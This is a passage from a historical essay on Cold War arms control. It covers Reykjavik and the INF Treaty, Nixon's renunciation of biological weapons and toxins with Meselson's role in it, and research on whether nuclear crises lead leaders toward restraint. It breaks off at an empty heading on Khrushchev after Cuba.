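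Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The accident therefore cannot have been the source of his policy, though it may have made the danger more vivid to him.

### Reykjavik, 11 and 12 October 1986

Negotiations stalled after Geneva, and in September 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to suggest a quick meeting in Iceland or London. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of papers from both governments, shows how differently the two sides prepared. On 4 October Gorbachev told his staff to draft a position with "breakthrough potential" and named eliminating nuclear weapons as the final goal. The same day, a Soviet specialist at the White House predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy" about a future summit in the United States. Secretary of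 State Shultz expected no more than preparations for that summit.

On the first morning, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons, the long-range arms that each country aimed at the other, and to substantially cut the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington. He proposed that both countries remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe, and he dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French weapons too. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 for at least ten years and to confine work on space weapons to the laboratory. The treaty allowed each side only a small, ground-based missile defence.

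Reagan called this encouraging but objected that Moscow could move its mobile missiles from Asia to Europe, so it had to cut those as well. He also wanted to replace the ABM Treaty with a new treaty. Under it, the United States would share its missile defence with the Soviet Union, and both would scrap their ballistic missiles before either deployed a shield. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet Union wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty and the United States wanted to destroy it.

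Experts worked through the night and agreed on the outline of the 50% cut, but made no progress on missile defence. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Soviet team, told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that the US offer required "an exceptional level of trust".

The next morning Gorbachev conceded on Asia. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, he accepted an American formula that allowed no medium-range missiles in Europe, 100 Soviet warheads in Asia, and 100 American warheads on US territory. Reagan agreed. Gorbachev then asked when the United States would start making concessions.

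By the last session, that afternoon, the two sides had written texts that looked very similar.

| | Final American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve strategic arms | Halve strategic arms |
| Next five years | Eliminate all ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic arms, including bombers |
| Missile defence during the ten years | Stay in the ABM Treaty and do the research, development and testing it permits | Stay in the ABM Treaty and test space-based parts only in laboratories |
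| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences | Negotiate what to do next |

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for this session shows the two men reaching the subject of abolition almost by accident. Gorbachev asked why the American text covered all strategic arms in the first five years but only ballistic missiles in the next five. As they tried to sort this out, Reagan said it would be fine with him "if we eliminated all nuclear weapons". Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan proposed that the negotiators in Geneva draft the agreement for Gorbachev to sign in the United States, and Gorbachev agreed.

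Gorbachev then returned to the ABM Treaty and insisted on the word "laboratory". Reagan refused. The two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted, and Reagan favoured a looser reading that allowed outdoor tests. He said he had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and that the right-wing press was already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said that people would call him a fool if he went home having allowed tests in space. Reagan asked him to concede the point as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that he could have bought American grain as a favour, but this was a matter of principle. The two men then gathered their papers and left.

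A single word had kept Reagan and Gorbachev from agreeing to scrap all ballistic missiles in ten years. They were further from abolishing all nuclear weapons, because they had discussed it for only a few minutes. Nobody had written a text, worked out how to verify abolition, or asked Britain, France and China. A presidential directive of 3 November left out what Reagan and Shultz had said about abolition, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that even eliminating missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. In Moscow, the officers who had drafted the January plan still hoped to benefit from an advantage in those forces. If the leaders had signed, both would have had to fight for the agreement at home, and Reagan could well have lost.

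Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they disagreed over missile defence because deep cuts make a shield more powerful. A defence that can stop 50 missiles is almost useless against thousands, but it can stop a whole arsenal of 50. Reagan wanted a shield in case a future "madman" built nuclear weapons after everyone else had given them up. Gorbachev was thinking of the years before abolition, when the Soviet Union would have few missiles left and the first strike that Warsaw Pact officials had feared in 1983 would be easier.

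Still, Gorbachev had told Reagan the day before that SDI did not worry him, and he soon softened his demand. At a Politburo session on 30 October, he and Shevardnadze discussed when to reveal a new position that would allow tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say he had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. That slightly overstates the change, since Reagan had refused to rule out tests in space, but Gorbachev had dropped the laboratory restriction that ended the summit less than three weeks earlier.

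### Untying the package, February 1987

After Reykjavik the Soviet Union still refused to sign anything on medium-range missiles without agreements on strategic arms and missile defence. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo decided to "untie the package" and negotiate on the medium-range missiles separately. Several people had urged this, giving different reasons.

The most famous was Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. Gorbachev had recently let him return to Moscow after nearly seven years of internal exile. On 11 February Stone and von Hippel visited his apartment. Stone suggested that he urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and accept the cuts, and Sakharov said he had been thinking the same. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. A few days later, at a scientists' forum that Velikhov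 had helped to organise, Sakharov argued publicly that SDI would never have much military value, so it made no sense to hold up reductions because of it. Some Soviet strategists at the forum criticised him heavily.

American visitors were making a more political case. A group from the Council on Foreign Relations, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, came to Moscow in early February and told Akhromeyev that the package made progress impossible. Yakovlev analysed their visit in a memo to Gorbachev on 25 February, which the National Security Archive (2019) describes as the most powerful argument for untying the package. He wrote mainly about American politics, arguing that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, that the right was strong, and that Moscow needed a major initiative if it wanted any agreement before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union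 was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would look bad in Europe.

The Politburo's discussion the next day followed the memo closely. In the notes, published as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, is the first to suggest separating the SS-20s, the main Soviet medium-range missiles. Yegor Ligachev, later a conservative critic of Gorbachev, asked what the Soviet Union would lose by it. Gorbachev replied, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI." When the defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, brought up the British and French missiles, Gorbachev told him there would be no war with Britain or France. Shevardnadze wanted a gesture to make up for the nuclear test. Gorbachev closed by saying they should untie the package, and he announced the decision two days later.

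Nobody in the notes mentions Sakharov. Gorbachev's remark about the SS-20s also makes it harder to credit Sakharov, because it means Gorbachev was still defending the link with SDI less than two weeks after the forum. But the notes may not show how Gorbachev made up his mind, since the National Security Archive thinks the leaders had probably settled the matter in private before the session. In his book *Perestroika*, published later that year, Gorbachev wrote that the forum had made a great impression on him and that he had discussed it with the Politburo before they untied the package. This is weaker evidence than the memo and the notes, because he was presenting himself to Western readers as a man who listened to the world's thinkers. Von Hippel acknowledges Yakovlev's part, although he has every reason to emphasise the forum.

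Sakharov probably helped make the idea respectable. Savranskaya and Blanton think that fear of SDI had faded by early 1987, partly because of Velikhov and his fellow physicist Roald Sagdeev, but perhaps more because two summits had made the United States seem less threatening. Even so, the argument that prevailed was about Reagan's calendar and European opinion.

### What the treaty removed

Shultz came to Moscow in April 1987 and pressed for a ban on shorter-range missiles too, particularly the SS-23, which the Soviet army called the Oka and had only recently deployed. Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka even though the army had tested it to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's eventual lower limit of 500. Akhromeyev, who opposed this, joined the meeting only after the discussion of the Oka had ended, but the next day's newspapers made it look as if he had been there throughout.

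Many officers never forgave the concession, and Sokolov called it a "state crime". In May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. This gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov and other opponents of the treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton found a document that makes the concession look less generous. It lists a version of the Oka with a range of up to 600 kilometres, which Soviet officials proposed not to mention to the Americans.

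In July Gorbachev also agreed to destroy the medium-range missiles in Asia that he had meant to keep when he met Reagan at Reykjavik. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and remained in force until 2019. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range), and the United States destroyed 846 (677 and 169). According to *Milestones*, the State Department's official history, earlier treaties between the two countries had only limited future deployments.

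The inspection rules were also new. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks and watched the missiles being destroyed. For thirteen years they could visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, then 15, then 10. Each country could keep a permanent team at the gates of one missile factory on the other's territory. Soviet governments had long treated inspection as a cover for spying, but in 1987 Gorbachev's negotiators offered to go further than the Americans wanted.

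Gorbachev's restraint was partly calculated, since in return for giving up 1,846 missiles he got the American Pershing II missiles removed from Europe. He told The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe had been a mistake because it had allowed the United States to install the Pershings about five minutes' flight from Moscow, "like holding a gun to our head". He said the entire Soviet leadership had shared this view. Even a general who didn't care about abolishing nuclear weapons could support the treaty for that reason, and Savranskaya and Blanton think this is why the military accepted most of it.

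### What economic decline explains

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (winter 2000–01) that economic decline drove the change in Soviet policy. The Soviet economy was falling behind, the military took a huge share of its output, and isolation from Western companies' international production did more harm every year. On their account, Gorbachev's new ideas were largely a response to these pressures, and his conservative opponents had no convincing alternative.

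The Soviet economy got worse just as Gorbachev took power. Aspen Institute Central Europe's *The Father of Perestroika* puts the price of oil, the main Soviet source of foreign currency, at $35 a barrel in 1980 and less than $10 in 1986. Economic decline can also explain why Gromyko and Ligachev, who weren't reformers in Gorbachev's sense, supported separate talks. It may even explain why the terms were so unequal, because a weak bargainer accepts worse terms. But a ban would have required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles anyway, because it had more of them.

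But the treaty itself saved little money. The Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles, and the Oka was expensive to destroy. Velikhov called the claim that SDI had ruined the Soviet economy "complete nonsense", since Moscow had hardly spent anything in response. Nobody in the February notes uses the cost of weapons as an argument. Gorbachev's only substantial point about economics is that the Politburo should not count on a crisis of capitalism.

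Timing is a bigger problem for the economic explanation. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, and Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko had faced the same trend without drawing Gorbachev's conclusions. *Political learning by doing* makes the general point that changes in relative power are "indeterminate" as explanations, meaning they fit several policies. A declining state might cut its losses, as Gorbachev did. It might also hold on to its newest missiles because it has little else to bargain with, which is roughly what his generals wanted.

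Stein's account fits the order of events better. Gorbachev tried a package at Reykjavik, and it failed. He loosened his terms on testing, and that failed too, so he dropped the link altogether. But a shrewd negotiator with fixed beliefs would have behaved in much the same way. Chernyaev's diary and Gorbachev's dismissal of any war with Britain or France are better evidence that Gorbachev had come to see the West as less dangerous, because he was speaking in private, where his words gained him nothing with the Americans.

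Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists shaped Soviet policy. The Soviet system made this harder, because few people could reach the leader, but also easier, because a leader who was persuaded could act quickly. Velikhov's seismographs are an example. Velikhov told Spencer that he and Akhromeyev had brought about Andropov's August 1983 moratorium on anti-satellite weapons tests, so the scientists had some influence before Gorbachev, but they lacked a leader who would overrule the army for them.

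Decline therefore explains why Moscow wanted relief from the arms race, and probably why most of the Politburo went along, but not why Gorbachev gave up the Oka missile, welcomed inspectors or kept his own marshal out of the room.

### Conversion or a new leader?

Unlike leaders who came to regret their weapons, Gorbachev took office already committed to stopping the arms race, and his first large step, the testing moratorium, came within five months. The arrival of a new leader therefore explains more of the change in Soviet policy than a leader's change of mind does. However, the Politburo did not choose him to disarm, and an account published by the Hoover Institution argues that his course was not inevitable, since he spent four years overcoming, among other things, "his own dogmatic Communist heritage". He changed his mind in office about what Soviet security required, rather than about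 nuclear weapons themselves, and stopped thinking that it depended on equal numbers and a veto over SDI.

Gorbachev could not have got the treaty alone. When he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, nearly all of America's allies and much of the US government opposed the idea. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", but his formal reply dealt only with medium-range missiles. If Reagan had offered the zero option hoping for a refusal, he would have looked for a way out when Moscow finally accepted it, and he had several. Margaret Thatcher doubted that it was wise to ban shorter-range missiles as well. The US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to keep some medium-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him.

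Reagan could not have achieved the treaty alone either. He made his offer in 1981, and three Soviet leaders did not accept it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's early belligerence had only made Moscow more stubborn. Gorbachev was the harder of the two to replace because he made most of the concessions. It is difficult to name another Politburo member who would have offered what he did in 1987, whereas another American president might have accepted it, though perhaps more slowly.

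Gorbachev's concessions also changed Reagan's mind. The political scientist Barbara Farnham, whose work appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limber Side of Reagan*, found that by the end of his second term Reagan saw the conflict with Moscow largely as one of "mutual misperception". When a reporter in Moscow asked him in the spring of 1988 whether he still thought he was in an evil empire, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". *Geneva to Moscow* adds that Gorbachev had asked him through a private channel that March to say something like this, so the answer was partly a favour. But by the time Reagan took back the phrase, the treaty had been signed and he had seen Soviet behaviour change.

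## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons without a change of conviction

Reagan and Gorbachev both had strong views on nuclear weapons before they met, but Richard Nixon, US president from 1969 to 1974, left little sign of feeling strongly about biological weapons. He nevertheless renounced them completely on 25 November 1969, ten months after taking office, and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. His decision is mainly evidence that he thought the weapons were worth little, although a unilateral step is usually good evidence of a leader's convictions.

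The most detailed reconstruction is *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), by Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan. They found that Nixon saw the decision as a military and political calculation, not a moral issue. Many of the government's papers are now public, but there are no recordings to check them against. According to the *Note on Sources* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Nixon set up his voice-activated taping system only in February 1971, after the decision, so historians depend on what other people wrote down. The office also notes that he usually delegated arms control, though chemical and biological weapons were a partial exception.

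### A request from the Pentagon

By the late 1960s the US Army had a working biological arsenal, which Tucker described in an earlier book review, *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000). It contained two lethal bacteria (those that cause anthrax and tularemia), three incapacitating microbes, and two toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. The army had loaded these agents into bomblets and spray tanks and kept them in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Its main biological weapons laboratories were at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

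The arsenal was also becoming a political problem. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had accidentally killed 3,000 sheep. On 30 April 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for an immediate review. Kissinger ordered one in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), and the official notes to that memorandum quote Laird's worries about the structure of the programmes, the policy behind them and "our public posture". Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, adds that Laird expected the criticism to grow.

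The review began with Laird, the cabinet member responsible for the weapons. Kissinger shared his concern, advised Nixon to approve a study, and ordered it on 28 May.

Laird followed the study closely. In a handwritten note listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he reminded an official that he had requested the study and was "most interested in it". He also told his staff to stop using the abbreviation CBW, because it lumped chemical warfare together with biological research. He probably reasoned that if the public thought of nerve gas and anthrax as the same thing, the Pentagon would have to defend both or risk losing both.

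### From the review to the announcement

The president's science advisers finished a study of their own that summer and found that biological weapons had low military value. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's chief science adviser, sent Kissinger their recommendations that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. DuBridge also wanted the decision widely publicized, to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

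The Pentagon's contribution was so late that Kissinger moved the deadline for the whole study from 5 September to 5 October. Tucker and Mahan describe the Pentagon's papers as split, with the Joint Chiefs of Staff unwilling to give up the offensive programme.

On 30 October, according to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019), Kissinger set out three options for biological weapons to a group of senior officials. The group sent the options paper back for changes, including a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The two are hard to separate because anyone designing a mask or a vaccine against a germ weapon needs to know how the weapon would work. The revised report of 10 November covered whether to keep lethal weapons, whether to keep incapacitating ones, and whether to do research only.

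By then Laird favoured research only, for defence and to guard against technological surprise. On 17 November a State Department official, Ronald Spiers, advised the secretary of state to support him. When the National Security Council met the next day, only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive capability. According to the Office of the Historian's summary of the minutes, the meeting was mostly about chemical weapons, which suggests that the biological question was nearly settled beforehand.

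Nixon announced his decision a week later, at Fort Detrick according to Wampler but at the White House according to Tucker and Mahan. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) contains the formal order. Its first item, that officials stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare", came from Laird. Nixon also renounced all use of biological weapons, limited research to defence, and told Laird to propose how to dispose of the stocks. He backed a British draft treaty that led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and secretly broke.

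To carry out Nixon's order, Defense Secretary Laird proposed in July 1970 to destroy all the stocks, including 220 pounds of anthrax, to halve spending on biological research, from about $20 million a year, and to hand over the army's Fort Detrick laboratories and its production plant to the health department.

### What Nixon hoped to gain

Nixon told the public that biological weapons were unpredictable, potentially uncontrollable, and capable of causing global epidemics. Tucker called these reasons "demonstrably false" in his 2000 review. None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a pandemic. The army had also tested them at full scale. In trials over the Pacific in 1964, an aircraft released a 32-mile-long cloud of live bacteria, which drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

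Tucker found two other motives more plausible. American planners feared that poor countries would use biological weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, so Nixon wanted to signal that the weapons were not worth having. He may also have hoped to deflect criticism over Vietnam while keeping the option of modernising the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon.

The little private evidence available fits a political motive. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary for 25 November that Nixon wanted Kissinger to tell the White House staff what they had achieved. Nixon thought Lyndon Johnson could not have done it, because he lacked "the confidence of the people or the world leaders". He added that it would give the liberals on his staff something to think about. As Wampler points out, neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Memoirists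 usually exaggerate turning points, so Nixon's omission suggests that he did not remember the decision as one.

Laird's politics, the advisers' low opinion of the weapons and Nixon's eagerness for credit are enough to explain the decision, though Nixon may also have felt revulsion at germ warfare.

### The toxin decision of February 1970

The November order did not settle whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. Bacteria produce botulinum toxin, for example, but the toxin itself is not alive and cannot reproduce. If toxins were biological, Nixon had just renounced them, but if they were chemical, the army could keep them for retaliation, as it was keeping nerve gas.

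The toxin stockpile was small. Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on Kissinger's staff, reported on 18 December that it included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further research. Guhin recommended treating toxins as chemicals and judging them by their usefulness. Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, dated 31 December, ordered the agencies to examine toxins' military value and how the policy would look abroad.

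They came back with three options.

1. **Keep toxins, however produced.** The Joint Chiefs wanted to stay free to develop and stockpile them.
2. **Give up toxins from living organisms, but keep the right to make them chemically.** DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, called this the soundest way to carry out Nixon's policy. It would satisfy most critics, he thought, because the army would no longer need a biological production plant. The Pentagon's civilian leaders also favoured it.
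3. **Give up both kinds, and do only defensive research.** The State Department wanted this, and so did the head of the arms control agency, Gerard Smith.

The middle option would have preserved very little, because the United States did not yet know how to make toxins by chemical means, as the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, acknowledged on 12 February. Nixon would have been publicly defending his right to a weapon that nobody could produce. In a memo published by the State Department, Smith argued that both of the other options could be politically damaging because they would undermine the November announcement.

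Kissinger at first recommended the middle option but reportedly changed his mind at the last moment. Nixon chose the full ban, which became a formal order on 20 February. If the report is right, the change of mind was an adviser's, and it was about what would serve the president best.

### Meselson's case for restraint

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, usually gets the credit for that change. He came to the subject in 1963 as a summer consultant to the arms control agency. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, given when he was 94, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick and asking about a seven-storey building with fake windows. The colonel guiding him said it was for making anthrax, which would be a cheaper strategic weapon than a nuclear one.

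Meselson thought low cost was the wrong reason to make biological weapons. Unlike most countries, the United States could afford nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in keeping weapons of mass killing expensive. If it perfected a cheap one, it would be doing the research for every other country and would lose its advantage. A general could accept this argument without objecting to germ warfare.

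Meselson made the argument to the government for years with little result. He wrote papers for the arms control agency, whose director passed the matter to the White House. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, had hired Meselson at Harvard and knew him personally, but he replied that his staff were too busy. Meselson therefore got nowhere under Johnson, even with the same argument and a friend in the same office. By 1969 a defense secretary wanted a review, and Nixon had chosen Kissinger, another of Meselson's Harvard colleagues, as national security adviser.

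Meselson and Kissinger had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard and attended the same arms control seminar. Both were getting divorced in the 1960s, and Meselson remembers them complaining in Kissinger's office about how cold Harvard was. After Nixon's election they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write some papers.

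As well as relying on Kissinger, he got to know congressional aides, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and in July 1969 co-chaired a meeting of 29 specialists with the chemist Paul Doty, another friend of Kissinger's. Guhin is on the list of participants. The Salk Institute was one of the sponsors, and its head, Slater (1969), reported the results to Kissinger. The group thought that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent and was very interested in a former ambassador's proposal that the United States give them up unilaterally. Kissinger replied that the government's own study was well under way.

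In his best-known paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (January 1970), Meselson advised the government to ignore the technical dispute over definitions and ask what would serve its objectives, of which he named three.

The first was military need. Nerve gas acts quickly and penetrates the skin, so an enemy has to fight in a heavy protective suit. Toxins often act slowly, and a mask alone protects against them. Meselson thought it hardly mattered that a toxin might be deadlier per pound and so easier to transport. A chemical war in Europe would take tens of tons of nerve gas munitions a day, while American forces were already using thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day in Vietnam. He concluded that the military requirement for toxins was "no more than marginal".

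His second objective, preventing the spread of weapons, rested on the argument from 1963. The United States could afford conventional firepower on a scale that few countries could approach, and toxins might give poorer enemies a way to catch up. It was better to discourage them, partly "by not pioneering their technology".

The third was the president's authority and credibility. Meselson quoted a *Washington Post* editorial of 9 January, which said of Nixon, "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism." Meselson warned that with a toxin programme Nixon would lose the initiative he had gained and make cynics of people who would otherwise support him. He wrote that most people found such a programme abhorrent, but he presented this as a fact about public opinion that the president would have to deal with. Other people's moral feelings could therefore influence Nixon's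 decision even if he did not share them.

### Meselson's memories and the documents

Statecraft introduces the interview by saying that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man". Meselson's account is more careful, but it still makes his memo decisive. In February 1970, Nixon and Kissinger were at Key Biscayne, Florida, with a decision paper that offered the three options. Kissinger could not find the memo, so at about eight in the evening he telephoned Meselson to ask for it. Meselson was out to dinner, so Kissinger tried Doty. By about eleven Kissinger had found a copy, and he told Doty that the president had chosen the full ban. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on the president's authority and credibility was the only part that had mattered to Nixon. He added, in cruder language, that nobody cared about toxins.

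The documents confirm that the memo reached Kissinger. He thanked Meselson for it on 27 January, and on 9 February Guhin gave Kissinger a one-page outline of it before a planned meeting with Meselson. The outline includes the line about typhoid and botulism. Meselson's account is the only source for what happened at Key Biscayne, and he says he learned the details afterwards.

Some of Meselson's other recollections are wrong or doubtful. He told Statecraft that the memo contained nothing about toxins' lack of military usefulness, but that is its longest argument and first conclusion. As he remembered it, the editorial's question was how the president could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism", which would have been a poor argument because Nixon had not renounced nerve gas. He also doubted that the military had ever adopted a biological weapon as standard equipment, which is hard to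 reconcile with Tucker's list of loaded bomblets.

Meselson and Kissinger may not have been close friends. On 26 November 1969, after the *New York Times* had called him a close friend and neighbour of Kissinger's, Meselson wrote to apologise for any embarrassment. He said he would be glad if it were true, but he did not even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. The two men were certainly on first-name terms, and Meselson may have been protecting Kissinger from the suggestion that a Harvard friend was making policy.

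A White House note of Kissinger's telephone call with Meselson on the evening of the 1969 announcement gives a better idea of how Kissinger saw him. Meselson asked whether his paper on the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against gas and germ warfare had been of any use. Kissinger said it had been good because it showed people inside and outside the government working together, and that they had done so quietly, which made it hard for anyone to organise opposition. By this account, Meselson had given Kissinger political cover more than a reason to act. But Kissinger was being polite to an ally, so his praise may not be a reliable guide either.

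*The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, is a counterpart here to *The Day After*. Meselson says he gave Kissinger a copy. Kissinger passed it to Nixon and later said it had made a big impression and got him interested in biological weapons. The novel may have had that effect, but the review took place because of Laird's letter, and its result followed from the agencies' papers.

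Later versions make the story still more personal. In the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), Nixon asks Kissinger to investigate, and Kissinger meets Meselson by chance at an airport. The account omits Laird's request and says Nixon stopped all research, although he kept defensive research.

Meselson probably made little difference to the decision of November 1969, since Laird, the science advisers and the State Department had already reached much the same position. The case that he influenced the toxin decision is stronger, because Kissinger, DuBridge and the Pentagon's civilians all initially favored the middle option. But Smith was making the same point about credibility inside the government, and the *Post* had made it publicly, so Nixon might well have chosen the full ban without Meselson.

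### Giving up a weapon of little value

Nixon's choices across the whole range of chemical and biological weapons followed their military value closely.

| Weapon | Military value, as officials saw it | Nixon's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low, and nothing added to the nuclear deterrent | Renounce and destroy |
| Toxins | Small, with only the incapacitating one worth research | Renounce and destroy |
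| Nerve gas and other lethal chemicals | Useful for deterring or answering a chemical attack | Keep, but never use first |
| Tear gas and herbicides | In regular use in Vietnam | Keep using |

Guhin noted in February 1970 that American forces were using about 100 tons of tear gas a month in Vietnam. Slater's group and Meselson both objected to its use, and DuBridge wanted a policy that would answer the critics, but the administration mainly wanted to get the Geneva Protocol through the Senate without giving up tear gas. Meselson was the same close friend of Kissinger's, and his memos on tear gas were as clear as those on biological weapons, but his objections failed because the army was using tear gas.

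The Pacific trials had shown that germ weapons could threaten whole cities, but these weapons had little value to the United States because it already had nuclear weapons for that purpose. Meselson's argument about their cheapness depended on their being effective, since nobody needs to worry about poor countries acquiring a weapon that doesn't work. His case was strongest for a country that was rich and already well armed. A government without nuclear weapons could accept every fact in his memo and conclude that it should start a toxin programme.

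## Comparisons across leaders and crises

Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear diplomacy, has compared the Cold War's nuclear crises. She concludes that close calls with nuclear war do not reliably move leaders toward restraint and arms control, and that a leader's existing beliefs are a better guide to what he did next. Her best-known example is Kennedy's test ban, which can also be explained with less reference to his beliefs. A fair test of her argument has to include leaders who believed in arms control but did not achieve it.

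### Do crises teach restraint?

Buchleiter's *Crises as Catalysts* presents a typical version of the view that Bidgood is testing. In October 2022, when Vladimir Putin was making nuclear threats over Ukraine, Buchleiter argued that the moments when nuclear war seems closest have tended to produce arms control. His main example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up the "hotline" for emergency messages and signed the test ban. He hoped that the war in Ukraine might have a similar effect, though he thought Russia was more likely to be a partner after Putin.

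In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?*, the abstract of a talk, Bidgood (2024) tests this view by comparing the policies leaders pursued after such crises with what the archives show they believed beforehand. He also draws on psychological research into "wakeup calls". People can draw opposite lessons from a near miss. A driver who skids to a stop just short of a wall may drive more slowly from then on, or may become more confident in the brakes. In experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who heard about a near miss often treated it as a success and took more risk afterwards.

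Presidents can split in the same way, so Bidgood thinks voters who want arms control should elect leaders who already value it rather than wait for the others to learn from events.

Most of this research is not yet easy to check. It began as a doctoral dissertation at King's College London, and Bidgood planned a book and a series of articles, according to *Sarah Bidgood*, a profile by IGCC, the University of California institute where she was a fellow. IGCC's *Postdoc Conference Considers How Policymakers Will Tackle the Risks of Tomorrow* (2026) reports that she was still presenting the findings in April 2026. Her newer theory of how beliefs and crises combine to open a window of opportunity comes from the talk that CISSM summarised. These summaries and her 2025 interview give her conclusions but discuss only one crisis by name, Cuba. Readers cannot tell from them which other crises she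 counts or how she decides what a president believed beforehand.

Politicians say many things before they take office, so a historian who knows that a president later signed an arms control treaty will probably find some early remark in favour of one. To guard against this, the historian has to look for presidents who made the same remarks and lived through a crisis but signed nothing. Kennedy himself fit that description in 1961.

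### Kennedy and Eisenhower before the missile crisis

The missile crisis cannot have given Kennedy the idea of a nuclear test ban. He had supported one since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and took a strong stand on it in the 1960 campaign. He believed a ban would stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

His predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had wanted to stop testing too. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes him as personally interested in a halt but reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests. His motives were mixed. In 1954 he told the National Security Council that a moratorium would put the Russians "on the spot", because everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did stop testing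 in late 1958 while they negotiated, and by the spring of 1960 they were close to a partial ban. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended any chance that the Paris summit that month would settle the remaining points. The moratorium was still in place when Eisenhower left office, but there was no treaty.

Kennedy inherited the testing moratorium, which ended during a nuclear crisis. In 1961 Khrushchev was demanding that Western forces leave Berlin, and on 1 September, under pressure from his military, he resumed testing. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later, before he challenged the Soviet Union to a "peace race" at the United Nations on 25 September. He held off on atmospheric tests until April 1962. The two countries exploded more than 200 devices in 1961 and 1962.

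The Berlin crisis supports half of Bidgood's argument, since it was frightening and led to more testing. It fits the other half less well, because Kennedy already believed in a test ban and resumed testing anyway. By then, a July 1961 poll had found Americans in favour of testing by two to one, and the Soviet Union had just abandoned the moratorium on tests. If Kennedy held the same belief during the Berlin and Cuban crises, a year apart, and they led to opposite results, something besides his belief must have differed.

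### Khrushchev after Cuba

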